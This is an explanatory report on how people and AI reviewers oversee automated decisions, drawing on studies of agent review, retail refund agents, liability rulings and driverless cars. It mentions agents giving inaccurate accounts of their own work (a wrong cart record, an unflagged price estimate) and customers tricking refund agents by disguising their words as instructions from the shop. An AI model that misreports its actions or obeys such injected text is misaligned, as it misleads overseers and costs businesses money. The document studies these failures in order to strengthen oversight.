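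In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in while the agent worked. They asked it to order a pizza, list every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and calculate what a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Among the attempts that finished, the participant and agent together got the wrong result in 1 of 9 pizza attempts, 5 of 10 recipe attempts and 10 of 12 aquarium attempts. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

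The record could also be wrong. One participant read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

The second study came closer to review after the fact. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, looked at tasks the agent had already completed and judged whether each answer was correct. They saw the work in one of three summaries: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited text that linked each claim to a screenshot, or a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 percent with the cited text and 65 percent with the specification. Checking with the specification took almost nine minutes a task, compared with six and a half for the others. Each summary came with different tasks, so differences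 in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is a natural mistake with a flowchart, which shows a sensible plan but not the agent's errors in carrying it out.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked the specification to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 73 percent with the old display and 77 percent with the new one, a difference well within chance for such a small group. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the whole gain came from wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

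The new display seemed to speed up the work. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with it and 271 without it. But those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it when they used the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 without it. That increase is only just distinguishable from chance.

The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent's record showed as met, even when the record was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect the ticks contributed to the false confidence. In the kettle case, a display like this would put a tick beside "more than 30 days since delivery".

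Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task again themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in results between the two displays. Few people would redo a routine decision to check it, so catch rates in ordinary work could well be lower.

### Checks that could not expose the defect

Reviewers can work hard and still run the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills oversee a coding agent. The agent wrote each participant six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a blatant defect that made the supplied tests fail, and one had a silent defect but passed those tests. Participants were warned that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and fix the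 code before handing it over.

They found and fixed 28 (39 percent) of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43 they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

One of the tasks was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to think of trying a charge with an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. The researchers sorted all 71 cases by how far the checking got:

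| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied tests alone | 6 |
| Ran only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Found the defect with a relevant check and fixed it | 26 |
| Fixed it by another route | 2 |

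In 28 cases, people made an extra effort that could not have exposed the defect. An organisation that counts completed checks would have recorded all 28 as reviewed.

Time spent on a task was a better sign of good checking. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not, although fixing a defect takes time. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate good checking from bad. Python beginners fixed 17 percent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

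A visible failure may make people more attentive, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence, but it suggests that an alarm might make reviewers more careful for little more than the next case.

The silent defects also varied widely in difficulty. Participants fixed 75 percent of them in the billing task and 8 percent in the hardest task. The overall catch rate of 39 percent therefore depends on the mix of defects, and a different mix could easily have produced 20 or 60 percent.

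### Letting people change a decision before it takes effect

Reviewers who can change a decision before it takes effect may also make it worse. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) compared full automation with a process in which people could intervene first. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used nine facts about each American high school student to predict how that student had ranked in a national mathematics test. Participants earned more for accurate predictions.

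Before each block of five predictions, participants chose whether to take them from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them the two were equally accurate on average, and picked predictions so that the model's and the person's never differed by more than two percentile points. Of the participants, 184 could change the predictions they received and 108 could not.

People chose the model 66 percent of the time when its prediction was final, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. Those who could adjust it were also more confident in the result, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41. But their predictions were slightly worse, with an average error of 18.0 percentile points compared with 17.4 for people who could change nothing. The difference in error is statistically significant.

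Participants changed 63 percent of the predictions, but they were less likely to change the least accurate ones. They adjusted 60 percent of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64 percent of the more accurate predictions. When they adjusted one of the worst predictions, they also moved it less, by 9.6 points instead of 11.3.

A likely reason is that participants had no information that the model lacked. If an unusual student's profile led the model to an error, it probably misled the participants too. A clerk who sees only the kettle software's count of days is in the same position. Sele and Chugunova also point out that experts might do better than the student participants, and that the participants never learned how accurate they had been.

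Participants also showed some automation bias. When they changed a prediction, they moved it about 0.9 points less if they believed it came from the model, although the model's predictions and the human ones were nearly identical.

This experiment tested intervention before a decision takes effect, so it shows that prior approval can fail too. The earlier arithmetic was generous to approval both in giving it an 80 percent catch rate and in assuming that reviewers never spoil a correct decision. The result is not unusual. A review of 106 experiments, cited by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, found that people and AI working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

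### Random quality review at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from American veterans whose benefits claims the government has refused. About 90 judges used to decide some 50,000 cases a year, and the Board checked a random sample of their decisions, much as a company might audit its software.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied this programme as a natural experiment. Between 5 and 10 percent of the judges' draft opinions were randomly selected for review by a team of staff attorneys. When the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the opinion before the Board issued it. The researchers compared reviewed and unreviewed cases among nearly 600,000 decided between 2003 and 2016. Review had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed further or how often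 the higher court sent cases back.

Ho and colleagues blame this on the programme's second purpose, which was to calculate the Board's accuracy rate. Each error the team recorded made the Board look worse. Late detection was not the cause, since the attorneys read the opinions while judges could still change them.

The Board told Congress and the public that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate, but it counted errors very leniently, Stanford News reported in *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019). When the review team's attorneys read a decision and recorded no error, and the veteran appealed, the court still sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time. Veterans probably appealed the weaker decisions, so this isn't the error rate for everything the team approved.

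David Ames, one of the researchers, had previously run the Board's quality review office. He told Stanford News that he had come to suspect the office's work was not helping veterans.

Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, testified to Congress for its audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, that the review team still counted only errors it considered "undebatable". The team could report an error to the judge only if most of its attorneys and their chief agreed. The judge could ignore the report, and the Board did not track whether judges corrected the errors. It also had not fully analysed what caused its most common errors. Over three fiscal years, the court sent back about 80 percent of the decisions that veterans appealed, often because the Board had not explained its findings well enough.

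The natural experiment could not measure every benefit of review. The Board also used the results to train judges, and if that training improved all their decisions, comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases would not show the improvement. A company that audits software can fix the cause of an error more easily, since one correction to the date rule changes every later refund decision, while the Board had to persuade some 90 judges. But if managers are judged by the number of errors the audit reports, the company will have the same reason as the Board to report few.

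### AI reviewers before and after the action

Few experiments directly compare review before an action with review after it on the same cases. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did so, but with AI models as the reviewers. Other models did the work in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where they paid compensation for late deliveries, handled product recalls and corrected stock records. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy or two customers with the same name. Software compared the final refunds, emails and stock levels with the correct ones.

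The researchers collected 62 runs in which a worker had failed and usually failed again when it retried. For the review after the fact, a model was given the whole run and told that it had failed. It named one step and the action the worker should have taken there instead. In the live version, a supervising model followed the run and could replace one action, but only just before an irreversible step such as a refund or an email. It was not told how the run would end. The researchers also mixed in 25 successful runs to test for false alarms.

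To score a correction, they restored the simulation to the moment before the chosen step, carried out the new action and let the same worker finish the task by itself. They did this five times. Because the worker might succeed on a second attempt by luck, they also ran a placebo five times, restoring the same moment but repeating the worker's original action before letting it continue. *Causal repair* is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the placebo.

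In one late-delivery case, the worker failed to send the customer a complete email. Several reviewers replaced the email at step 43. The worker then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one of five under the placebo, for a causal repair of 80 points. Another reviewer changed a refund at step 42. The worker then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five under the placebo, for a causal repair of minus 60 points.

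As a placebo, the researchers restarted runs at random steps and changed nothing, and workers still succeeded 28 percent of the time. Without this comparison, a reviewer would get credit for all of those successes.

The best of 13 models reviewing after the fact reached a causal repair of 51 points, though no difference between any two of the 13 was statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failed runs:

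| Model | Causal repair after the run | Causal repair live | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the gap for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically significant. Sol was among the better reviewers after a failure but the weakest of the five live supervisors. It intervened in all 62 failing runs, but 81 percent of its interventions made the worker read another document or order, compared with 41 to 48 percent for the other supervisors. It also tended to intervene early. In 40 percent of runs, it did so before the step it named when reviewing the same run afterwards. The worker then still had to make the crucial decision and could repeat its mistake, whereas after the run Sol could identify the wrong action and replace it.

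Another possible reason is that Sol wrote much less reasoning at each check than the two best supervisors, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek model is small, and anyone can download it. Whatever the reason, a company that chooses its live monitor by how well models explain past failures could pick the wrong one.

The scores for review after the fact come from a simulation that the researchers could rewind, but a real shop cannot unsend an email. Causal repair therefore measures how well a reviewer diagnosed the failure, and gives little indication of how much harm the shop could still undo. The reviewer also knew that something had gone wrong, as staff investigating a confirmed complaint do, but an auditor reading a random sample does not.

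The study covers a single simulated business, and 41 of the 62 failures came from one small model. Most models showed no clear gap between the two jobs, and the true gap for Sol could be from about 5 to 23 points.

### How oversight can wear down the overseer

All the user studies above were short, so they cannot show what happens to people who review AI decisions for years. The long-term effects are a concern because of an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automatic system does, the less its operators practise the work and the less they know about what is going on, so they are least prepared to step in when the system fails and their skill matters most.

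Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who oversee AI agents. When an agent repeatedly asks for permission, its user starts approving requests without paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Users who delegate their work also get less practice at looking for evidence and weighing alternatives, so their judgement weakens, and newcomers may never develop it.

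They also describe how training could make this worse. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. A tired reviewer is more likely to approve a plan that comes with a short, confident summary. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of good work, training will favour such summaries, which make the next plan harder to judge.

Each step is plausible, but the paper is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own. It draws on other research, including users' own accounts and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI system. Much of this research concerns AI use in general, and writing an essay with AI is quite different from checking a decision. Dissanayake and colleagues found no sign that people who often used agents were worse at catching defects, though they compared different people at one point in time rather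 than tracking individuals.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but only long-term studies can settle this. They also consider the objection that better records and explanations will solve the problem, and reply that these are necessary but not enough. The third Microsoft study supports this reply, since people missed just as many errors with its better display.

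Approval fatigue should be less of a problem in review after the fact, because auditors do not face a stream of permission requests with work waiting on each one. Loss of skill could be a bigger problem. If software decides every refund, after a few years the shop may have auditors who have never handled a refund claim themselves.

### Remedies for weak reviewing

Mitchell and colleagues collected many proposed remedies but did not test them. They include regular breaks, rotation between tasks and rules that keep anyone who benefits from an approval away from the review. The example of the Board of Veterans' Appeals is a good argument for such rules. Three of the proposed remedies are especially relevant to people who review decisions afterwards.

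**Planted errors.** An organisation can mix decisions it knows are wrong into reviewers' work and count how many they catch. If reviewers start missing more of them, it can give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. It can also use the measured catch rate, instead of an assumed one, to estimate how many real errors there were. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors and find six real ones in an audit, the audit probably contained about ten real errors. Planting errors is easy in an audit because the false cases never reach a customer.

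The measured rate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* expresses this with a formula. Let b be the chance that the system gets a given case wrong and t the chance that the reviewer then misses the error. The share of cases in which an error escapes both is

E[b]·E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where E is the average over all cases and Cov, the covariance, is positive when the cases that mislead the system also tend to mislead the reviewer.

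Suppose a company's software decides 10,000 claims, half of them easy and half hard. It makes 10 errors on the easy claims and 90 on the hard ones. Reviewers miss 10 percent of the errors in easy claims and 50 percent of those in hard ones, so they miss 46 of the 100 errors. If the company tests the same reviewers by planting 100 errors evenly across all the claims, they miss only 30 of the planted errors. The company would conclude that they catch 70 percent of the software's errors when they catch 54 percent. It can reduce this bias by modelling the planted errors on real ones that customers' appeals have revealed.

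Mitchell and colleagues offer no evidence that planted errors keep reviewers alert. *Looks Fine to Me* comes close to testing this, because its participants learned after the first round which of their solutions had failed. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28 percent in that round to 51 percent in the second. They did not run extra checks more often, but more of their checks were relevant, and they understood the results better. Their confidence hardly changed. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice alone may explain some or all of the improvement.

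*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments on whether judging a case before seeing an AI's advice protects people from its errors. Participants judged defendants accused of various crimes and received advice from what they believed was an AI system, either before or after making their own judgement. Incorrect advice affected their judgement, particularly when they saw it first. The trials were simulated. Because a person still made the decision, the result applies most directly to augmentation, where AI advises a human decision-maker.

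The method suits audits well. A shop can give the auditor the claim without the software's decision, then compare the two decisions. This takes about as much work as deciding the claim from scratch, so a shop can do it for 1 percent of its decisions but not for all of them. The auditor also needs the original evidence, such as the delivery date, not just the software's count of days.

People may resist such methods. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that users prefer systems that do less to discourage overreliance.

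Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI so that they keep the skill to judge it, but they do not test this. The higher catch rates of skilled programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* suggest that the skill is worth keeping, though they do not show that occasional practice is enough to keep it. Auditors who decide each sampled claim before seeing the software's answer would get some of this practice in their normal work.

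## Deployed systems: retail agents that settle customer complaints

Companies can now buy software that handles some customer complaints from the first message to the refund. On 30 November 2026 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced a feature called Resolutions for its call-centre product, Amazon Connect Customer. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how an AI agent verifies the order, confirms that the shop sent the wrong item, generates a return address and issues the refund. AWS says the agent passes the case to a person only if the refund exceeds a limit the company approved in advance or the case needs human judgement.

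Exactly a year earlier, AWS had announced agents that were closer to augmentation. *Amazon Connect enhances its agent assistance capabilities* (2025) describes agents that guide a human representative through a return. They fetch the order history, calculate the refund and start the return while the representative deals with the customer. With Resolutions, a refund below the limit can go out without a representative.

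### How an agent settles a complaint

Suppose the kettle shop installs an agent of this kind and lets it pay refunds of up to $100.

The agent first identifies the customer, for instance by a login or an order number. A mistake here could send money to a stranger. The shop can prevent most of that harm with a fixed rule that refunds go only to the card that paid for the order.

Next, the agent reads the order and the shop's policy. The kettle error happens here because the agent counts the 30 days from the wrong date. Limits and alarms are unlikely to catch a single such error, so the shop depends on an appeal or on an auditor who opens the delivery record.

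The agent then chooses a remedy, such as a refund, replacement or partial credit, or refuses to give one. Alarms that track refusals by group, like the earlier one for customers in remote areas, belong at this step.

If the remedy is a refund, the agent instructs the payment system to send the money. The $100 limit should be set in the payment system as well as in the agent's written instructions, because a persuasive customer may get a language model to ignore an instruction but cannot change the payment system's limit. The payment system is also the last point at which the shop can stop the money, so any later check is review after the fact.

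The agent logs the evidence, its decision and the result. The log should also include the version of the policy in force on the day of the decision. Without the policy version, an auditor reading the case a month later cannot tell whether the agent misread the rules or the shop has since changed them.

Finally, the agent closes the case or escalates it. CX Dive reports that in Amazon Connect, either the customer or the agent can start the handover to a person. If the handover comes before the remedy, a person makes the decision. The shop draws its audit sample from the closed cases.

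A limit on the size of each refund does not limit the number of refunds. If a fault makes the agent pay 200 undeserved $60 refunds a day, the shop loses $12,000 a day even though every payment is well under $100. A cap on the daily total would help. If the shop normally refunds about $30,000 a day and pauses the agent at $40,000, it would notice this fault on the first day.

AWS also sells tools for later review. One lets managers ask questions in ordinary language, such as why returns of wrong items rose last week. Another grades agents and identifies those that hand too many cases over to people, so that the company can improve them. Relying on this grade alone could mislead a company, because an agent that approves every claim under the limit would hand over very few cases and score very well. The company also needs to audit the cases its agents close.

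### Where a person still gives the instruction

Customer service advisers at L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, used to click through about 15 screens to give a customer a discount code, which took ten minutes. Now an adviser types a prompt and AI software generates the code in about a minute, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). The adviser still decides whether the customer gets a discount.

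An agent on the websites of two L'Oréal brands, YSL Beauty and Kiehl's, answers questions about order status without an adviser. It verifies the shopper, looks up the live tracking data and replies only in wording the company has approved in advance. L'Oréal wants to automate 60 percent of these requests.

This division of work seems sensible. A wrong answer about a parcel is usually a nuisance that the next tracking update corrects, while a discount costs the company money. Approved wording also prevents the agent from inventing a promise that the company would have to keep.

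L'Oréal reports that average handling time fell 64 percent across 25 North American brands, from seven minutes a case to about two and a half. That figure measures the advisers' speed, not the quality of their decisions, although clicking through 14 fewer screens is unlikely to have made those decisions worse.

### Handled by software or solved for the customer

Companies that automate customer service often report how many cases they handle without human involvement. In a newsletter, AWS says the industrial company Siemens has reached "90% autonomous call handling" with its agents. That figure may include callers who hung up in frustration, so it does not measure how many callers got what they needed.

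*Does your chatbot have to let customers reach a human?* by the software company Unless makes the same point about the deflection rate, the share of requests that never reach a support team. This rate rises when software solves a problem and also when "a customer gives up and leaves". The company sells customer-service software, so it has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of a number its own industry advertises.

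A retail agent can close many more complaints than it solves. In an invented example, an agent closes 900 of 1,000 complaints alone and passes the other 100 to staff. Within a week, 150 of the 900 customers come back about the same problem, and another 100 are still unhappy but do not complain again. The shop can truthfully report that its agent handled 90 percent of complaints, but the agent solved only 65 percent. The shop can count the 150 from its own records, but to learn about the other 100 it has to contact a random sample of the customers who did not come back.

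Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known case. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of all its customer-service chats. The assistant's work included refunds, returns and disputes. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff and that customers were as satisfied with it as with human staff. It also said that customers resolved their issues in under two minutes instead of eleven, and that repeat inquiries fell by 25 percent.

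Klarna reported all these figures itself while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The drop in repeat inquiries is the most informative because it gives some indication of whether problems stayed solved, but customers who give up also stop inquiring.

In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again, on flexible remote contracts, so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, although many commentators took the hiring as proof that the automation had failed. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million. The company had mainly changed how it served customers the assistant could not help. Its early satisfaction figures had looked fine,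 and it took more than a year to say publicly that quality had suffered.

Customers report much worse results in surveys than companies do in their announcements. The Consumentenbond, a Dutch consumer association, polled more than 10,000 people in 2026. Hart van Nederland's *Consumenten klaar met chatbots* (2026) reports that almost 90 percent disliked chatbots. Seven in ten of those who had used one got no answer to their question, and many then found it hard or impossible to reach an employee. People who join a consumer association's panel may complain more than most, but a 70 percent failure rate is hard to explain by that alone. The poll also covered chatbots in general, many of which probably cannot issue a refund.

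The second finding matters more for review after the fact, because if customers can appeal only through the chatbot that refused their claims, the shop may receive few appeals even when the chatbot makes many mistakes.

### Why one success is not enough

Benchmarks avoid some of these problems because the testers know the right outcome. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, published the widely used τ-bench (tau-bench) in 2024. In each test, one AI model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, while the agent under test has a written policy and tools to look up and change records. At the end, software compares the records with the correct ones, so an agent that refunds the wrong order fails even if it was pleasant to the customer. Canale and Soulis's simulated retailer used a similar check.

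Sierra's researchers ran the same tasks several times and introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded on about 61 percent of single attempts in the shop, but it succeeded on all eight of eight attempts for fewer than 25 percent of the tasks.

Two hypothetical agents show why the second figure is useful. Both succeed on 90 percent of attempts, but Agent A has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, while Agent B always succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and always fails on the rest.

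| Attempts that must all succeed | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | 90% |

A shop gets the same kinds of complaint thousands of times, so whether an agent fails consistently or intermittently affects customers and auditors. Agent B's consistent failures are easier to deal with, because a test before release would reveal them and an auditor who found one could predict the rest. Agent A might pass a test on each kind of complaint and then fail one in ten customers who have the same problem. An auditor who replayed a failed case would probably see it succeed and might wrongly dismiss the failure as a fluke.

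Scores have risen considerably. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 98.7 percent of the telecom tasks in a successor benchmark, τ²-bench, and 82 percent of the retail ones. Laboratories have released several stronger models since. Reliability can be much lower than the average score. An agent that averages 82 percent could succeed in all of eight attempts on anywhere from 20 to 82 percent of tasks, depending on how its failures are spread across them. At an average of 98.7 percent, the range is only 90 to 98.7 percent, so the difference between average score and reliability matters much less for a very accurate agent.

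As agents improve, some of their "failures" become debatable. In November 2025 Anthropic described a benchmark task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 dealt with an airline customer who wanted to change a basic economy booking. The airline's policy forbade this, but it allowed cabin upgrades and changes to upgraded bookings, so the model proposed upgrading first and then changing the flight. The benchmark marked this as a failure. A real airline might consider it excellent service or a costly loophole, and its auditors could not grade the case until someone had decided which it was.

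### Errors that nobody reports

Because complaints reveal wrongful refusals but few wrongful refunds, a shop that relies on them may make its agent too generous.

Here the shop has an advantage over the benefits agency discussed earlier. It pays for wrongful refunds itself, so it has a reason to look for them. It also has records that do not depend on complaints. It can compare refunds with the parcels returned to the warehouse, or refunds per sale with the same month last year. If refunds for broken kettles rise more than the number of broken kettles sent back, those refunds deserve a closer look.

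The shop has less reason to look for customers who accept a wrongful refusal. The agent may wrongly tell a customer that they have no legal right to a refund. If the customer believes this, the error won't show up in the complaints or the accounts. To find it, an auditor has to read the conversation and know the law.

Some companies choose to check for only one kind of error. In *Reviewing the Reviewer*, Du, Li and Huang (2026) describe how a large online marketplace handles appeals from sellers whose accounts it has restricted. A first reviewer screens each appeal, and a second, more thorough reviewer re-examines only the rejections. This protects honest sellers from hasty rejections, but if the first reviewer accepts a dishonest seller's appeal, the second never sees it.

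Du and colleagues, two of whom work at Amazon, also found that second reviewers often reverse a decision because they did an extra check, such as looking up a supplier or verifying an invoice. A language model that saw only the first reviewer's evidence matched the experts in 70.8 percent of cases. The researchers then made the system specify which checks supported each conclusion and let it request more information instead of guessing. These changes raised agreement to 87.5 percent, and adding a store of past cases raised it to 95.8 percent. In live use, agreement was 96.3 percent, and the experts agreed with every approval the system made.

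An agent that agrees with an expert can still be wrong, because the expert can be wrong too. The kettle agent mainly lacked evidence. It would get the case right if it had to look up the delivery date before refusing, but reasoning harder about day 34 would help little.

### Customers who manipulate the agent

Some customers lie to get refunds, as they did long before shops used AI. They may report that a parcel never arrived or send a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle. Image generators make such photographs easier to fake.

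Language models can also confuse the customer's words with the shop's instructions, because they receive both as text. A customer may write something that looks like an instruction from the shop, or hide such text in an attached document. Other customers keep arguing until the agent gives in.

Repeating a refused request can work because an agent's answers vary. If an agent wrongly grants 2 percent of the requests it should refuse, a customer who opens ten new chats has about an 18 percent chance of getting the money. A clerk would probably remember the earlier requests. The shop can show the agent earlier refusals in each new chat by attaching them to the order.

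One clerk's weakness is hard to find, but every customer deals with the same software, so a trick that works on it spreads quickly once someone posts the wording online. The resulting errors are not independent. There may be two on Monday and 500 on Thursday, so the average error rate from last month's audit won't predict them. Alarms are better suited to this than random samples. The shop can set alarms for a sudden rise in refunds, many claims to one address, identical wording from different accounts, or a cluster of claims just below the limit.

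Rules outside the agent limit the damage when a customer tricks it. The payment system can block a second refund on the same order even if the agent requests one. The shop can also delay the refund until the parcel is returned, which makes the decision reversible for a few days, but honest customers have to wait too.

### Who is responsible for the agent's mistakes

An early liability case involved a chatbot that could only give information. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could buy tickets immediately and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after flying, and Air Canada refused him the discount.

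Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot's words had been misleading and said the airline had noted the problem, but the airline still did not pay. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued, in effect, that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, holding that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was more accurate than another. It ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

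The case is a good example of a reviewer finding an error and failing to fix it, though the decision does not bind other courts and the sum is tiny. A person had looked at the case and recognised the mistake, which was easy to undo because the harm was only money. The customer had to wait another year for a tribunal to order the payment.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, has since taken the same view of agents that act. Its March 2026 guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, lists processing refunds among the uses businesses may be considering. The CMA tells them that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible".

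The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that a business answers for an agent as it would for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent, so a shop that rents its agent from AWS cannot refer customers' complaints about it to Amazon. The guidance from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* points out, but it shows what the CMA will expect when it uses its enforcement powers. The CMA can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

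The CMA accepts review after the fact as a way to control such agents. Downes writes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, an article for the consumer group Which?, that for returns the CMA suggests having someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. The CMA also expects businesses to act quickly when they find a problem. This is good advice, but the exchange in the kettle case would look proper, so the reviewer would also have to check the delivery record.

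Dutch regulators have concentrated on customers' access to a person. In October 2025, the consumer authority ACM and the data protection authority AP called on organisations to always let customers speak to an employee (*AP and ACM*, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). In spring 2026, after receiving reports of recurring problems, the ACM asked businesses, researchers and consumers for their experiences. It hoped to finish its guidelines that autumn, but on 30 November the two authorities published only a draft, which anyone can comment on until 11 January 2027.

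Under the draft's five principles, an organisation should make clear that the customer is talking to a chatbot, make the chatbot accessible to everyone, provide correct information, offer effective contact with an employee when needed, and monitor the risks. Welingelichte Kringen's *Vastgelopen in de chatbot?* (2026) reports that the regulators prefer to let customers choose between chatbot and employee at the start, with a button in the chat as an alternative. A chatbot that has failed to understand a few times should transfer the customer without being asked. Employees need not be available day and night, but the customer should get an answer within a reasonable time.

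The guidelines will not be binding either, and ignoring them will not in itself lead to a fine, but they rest on rules that already apply. Companies that sell online must give customers a telephone number and an email address before they enter a contract. Online platforms and marketplaces must offer a point of contact that does not rely only on automated tools. Dutch News' *Chatbots can't replace human customer service staff* (2025) reports that the European Commission is preparing to make this duty explicit for other businesses too. Data-protection law adds separate rights against some automated decisions.

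The Dutch draft would send some questions straight to a person, including those about illness, debt, death and divorce. The regulators say a bad answer can do more harm in such cases. Nieuws.nl's *ACM* (2026) quotes their example of people in debt with a question about a bill or a benefit, whose problems can pile up if they get no clear answer. A customer with a cracked kettle can usually wait a day for an employee to correct the agent, but one whose supplier is about to cut off their electricity may not be able to, even if the software classifies both conversations as equally simple.

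## Deployed systems: driverless cars and intervention only on faults

Most driving decisions cannot wait for a person's approval. A car at 40 miles an hour covers almost 60 feet a second, so it would travel nearly 300 feet while a person took five seconds to approve a manoeuvre. Stopping to wait for approval before every lane change would endanger the traffic behind. Driverless cars therefore make their own driving decisions. People help when a car sends a request, and others correct the software later.

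### What makes a car driverless

SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. According to the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a Level 4 car handles all of the driving without human intervention, but only in certain areas or conditions. If something fails, it must stop safely by itself (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026).

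Those areas and conditions are called the car's operating domain. They can include the type of road, the speed limit, the weather and the time of day. When the car can't continue, it must reach a safe state called the minimal risk condition, which usually means being stopped out of traffic.

At Level 2 the car steers and brakes, but a driver must watch the road constantly. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" has required this supervision in customers' cars, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the car requests it. Drivers at both levels may be slow or inattentive, but they are in the car. At Level 4 the car may be empty or carry only a passenger in the back seat.

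### Remote staff, field crews and investigators

Remote staff answer queries that cars send during a journey. Most companies do not let these workers steer, but Tesla does at up to 10 miles an hour, according to Markey's office. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a high-speed road at 2 miles an hour. As of February 2026, it had used the tool only in training.

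Field crews go to cars that cannot continue. Waymo tells passengers that its roadside team will arrive within a few minutes, unlock the car and get into the driver's seat. That wait can be too long in an emergency. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes how a police officer got into a Waymo car that was in the way at the scene of a shooting and drove it off.

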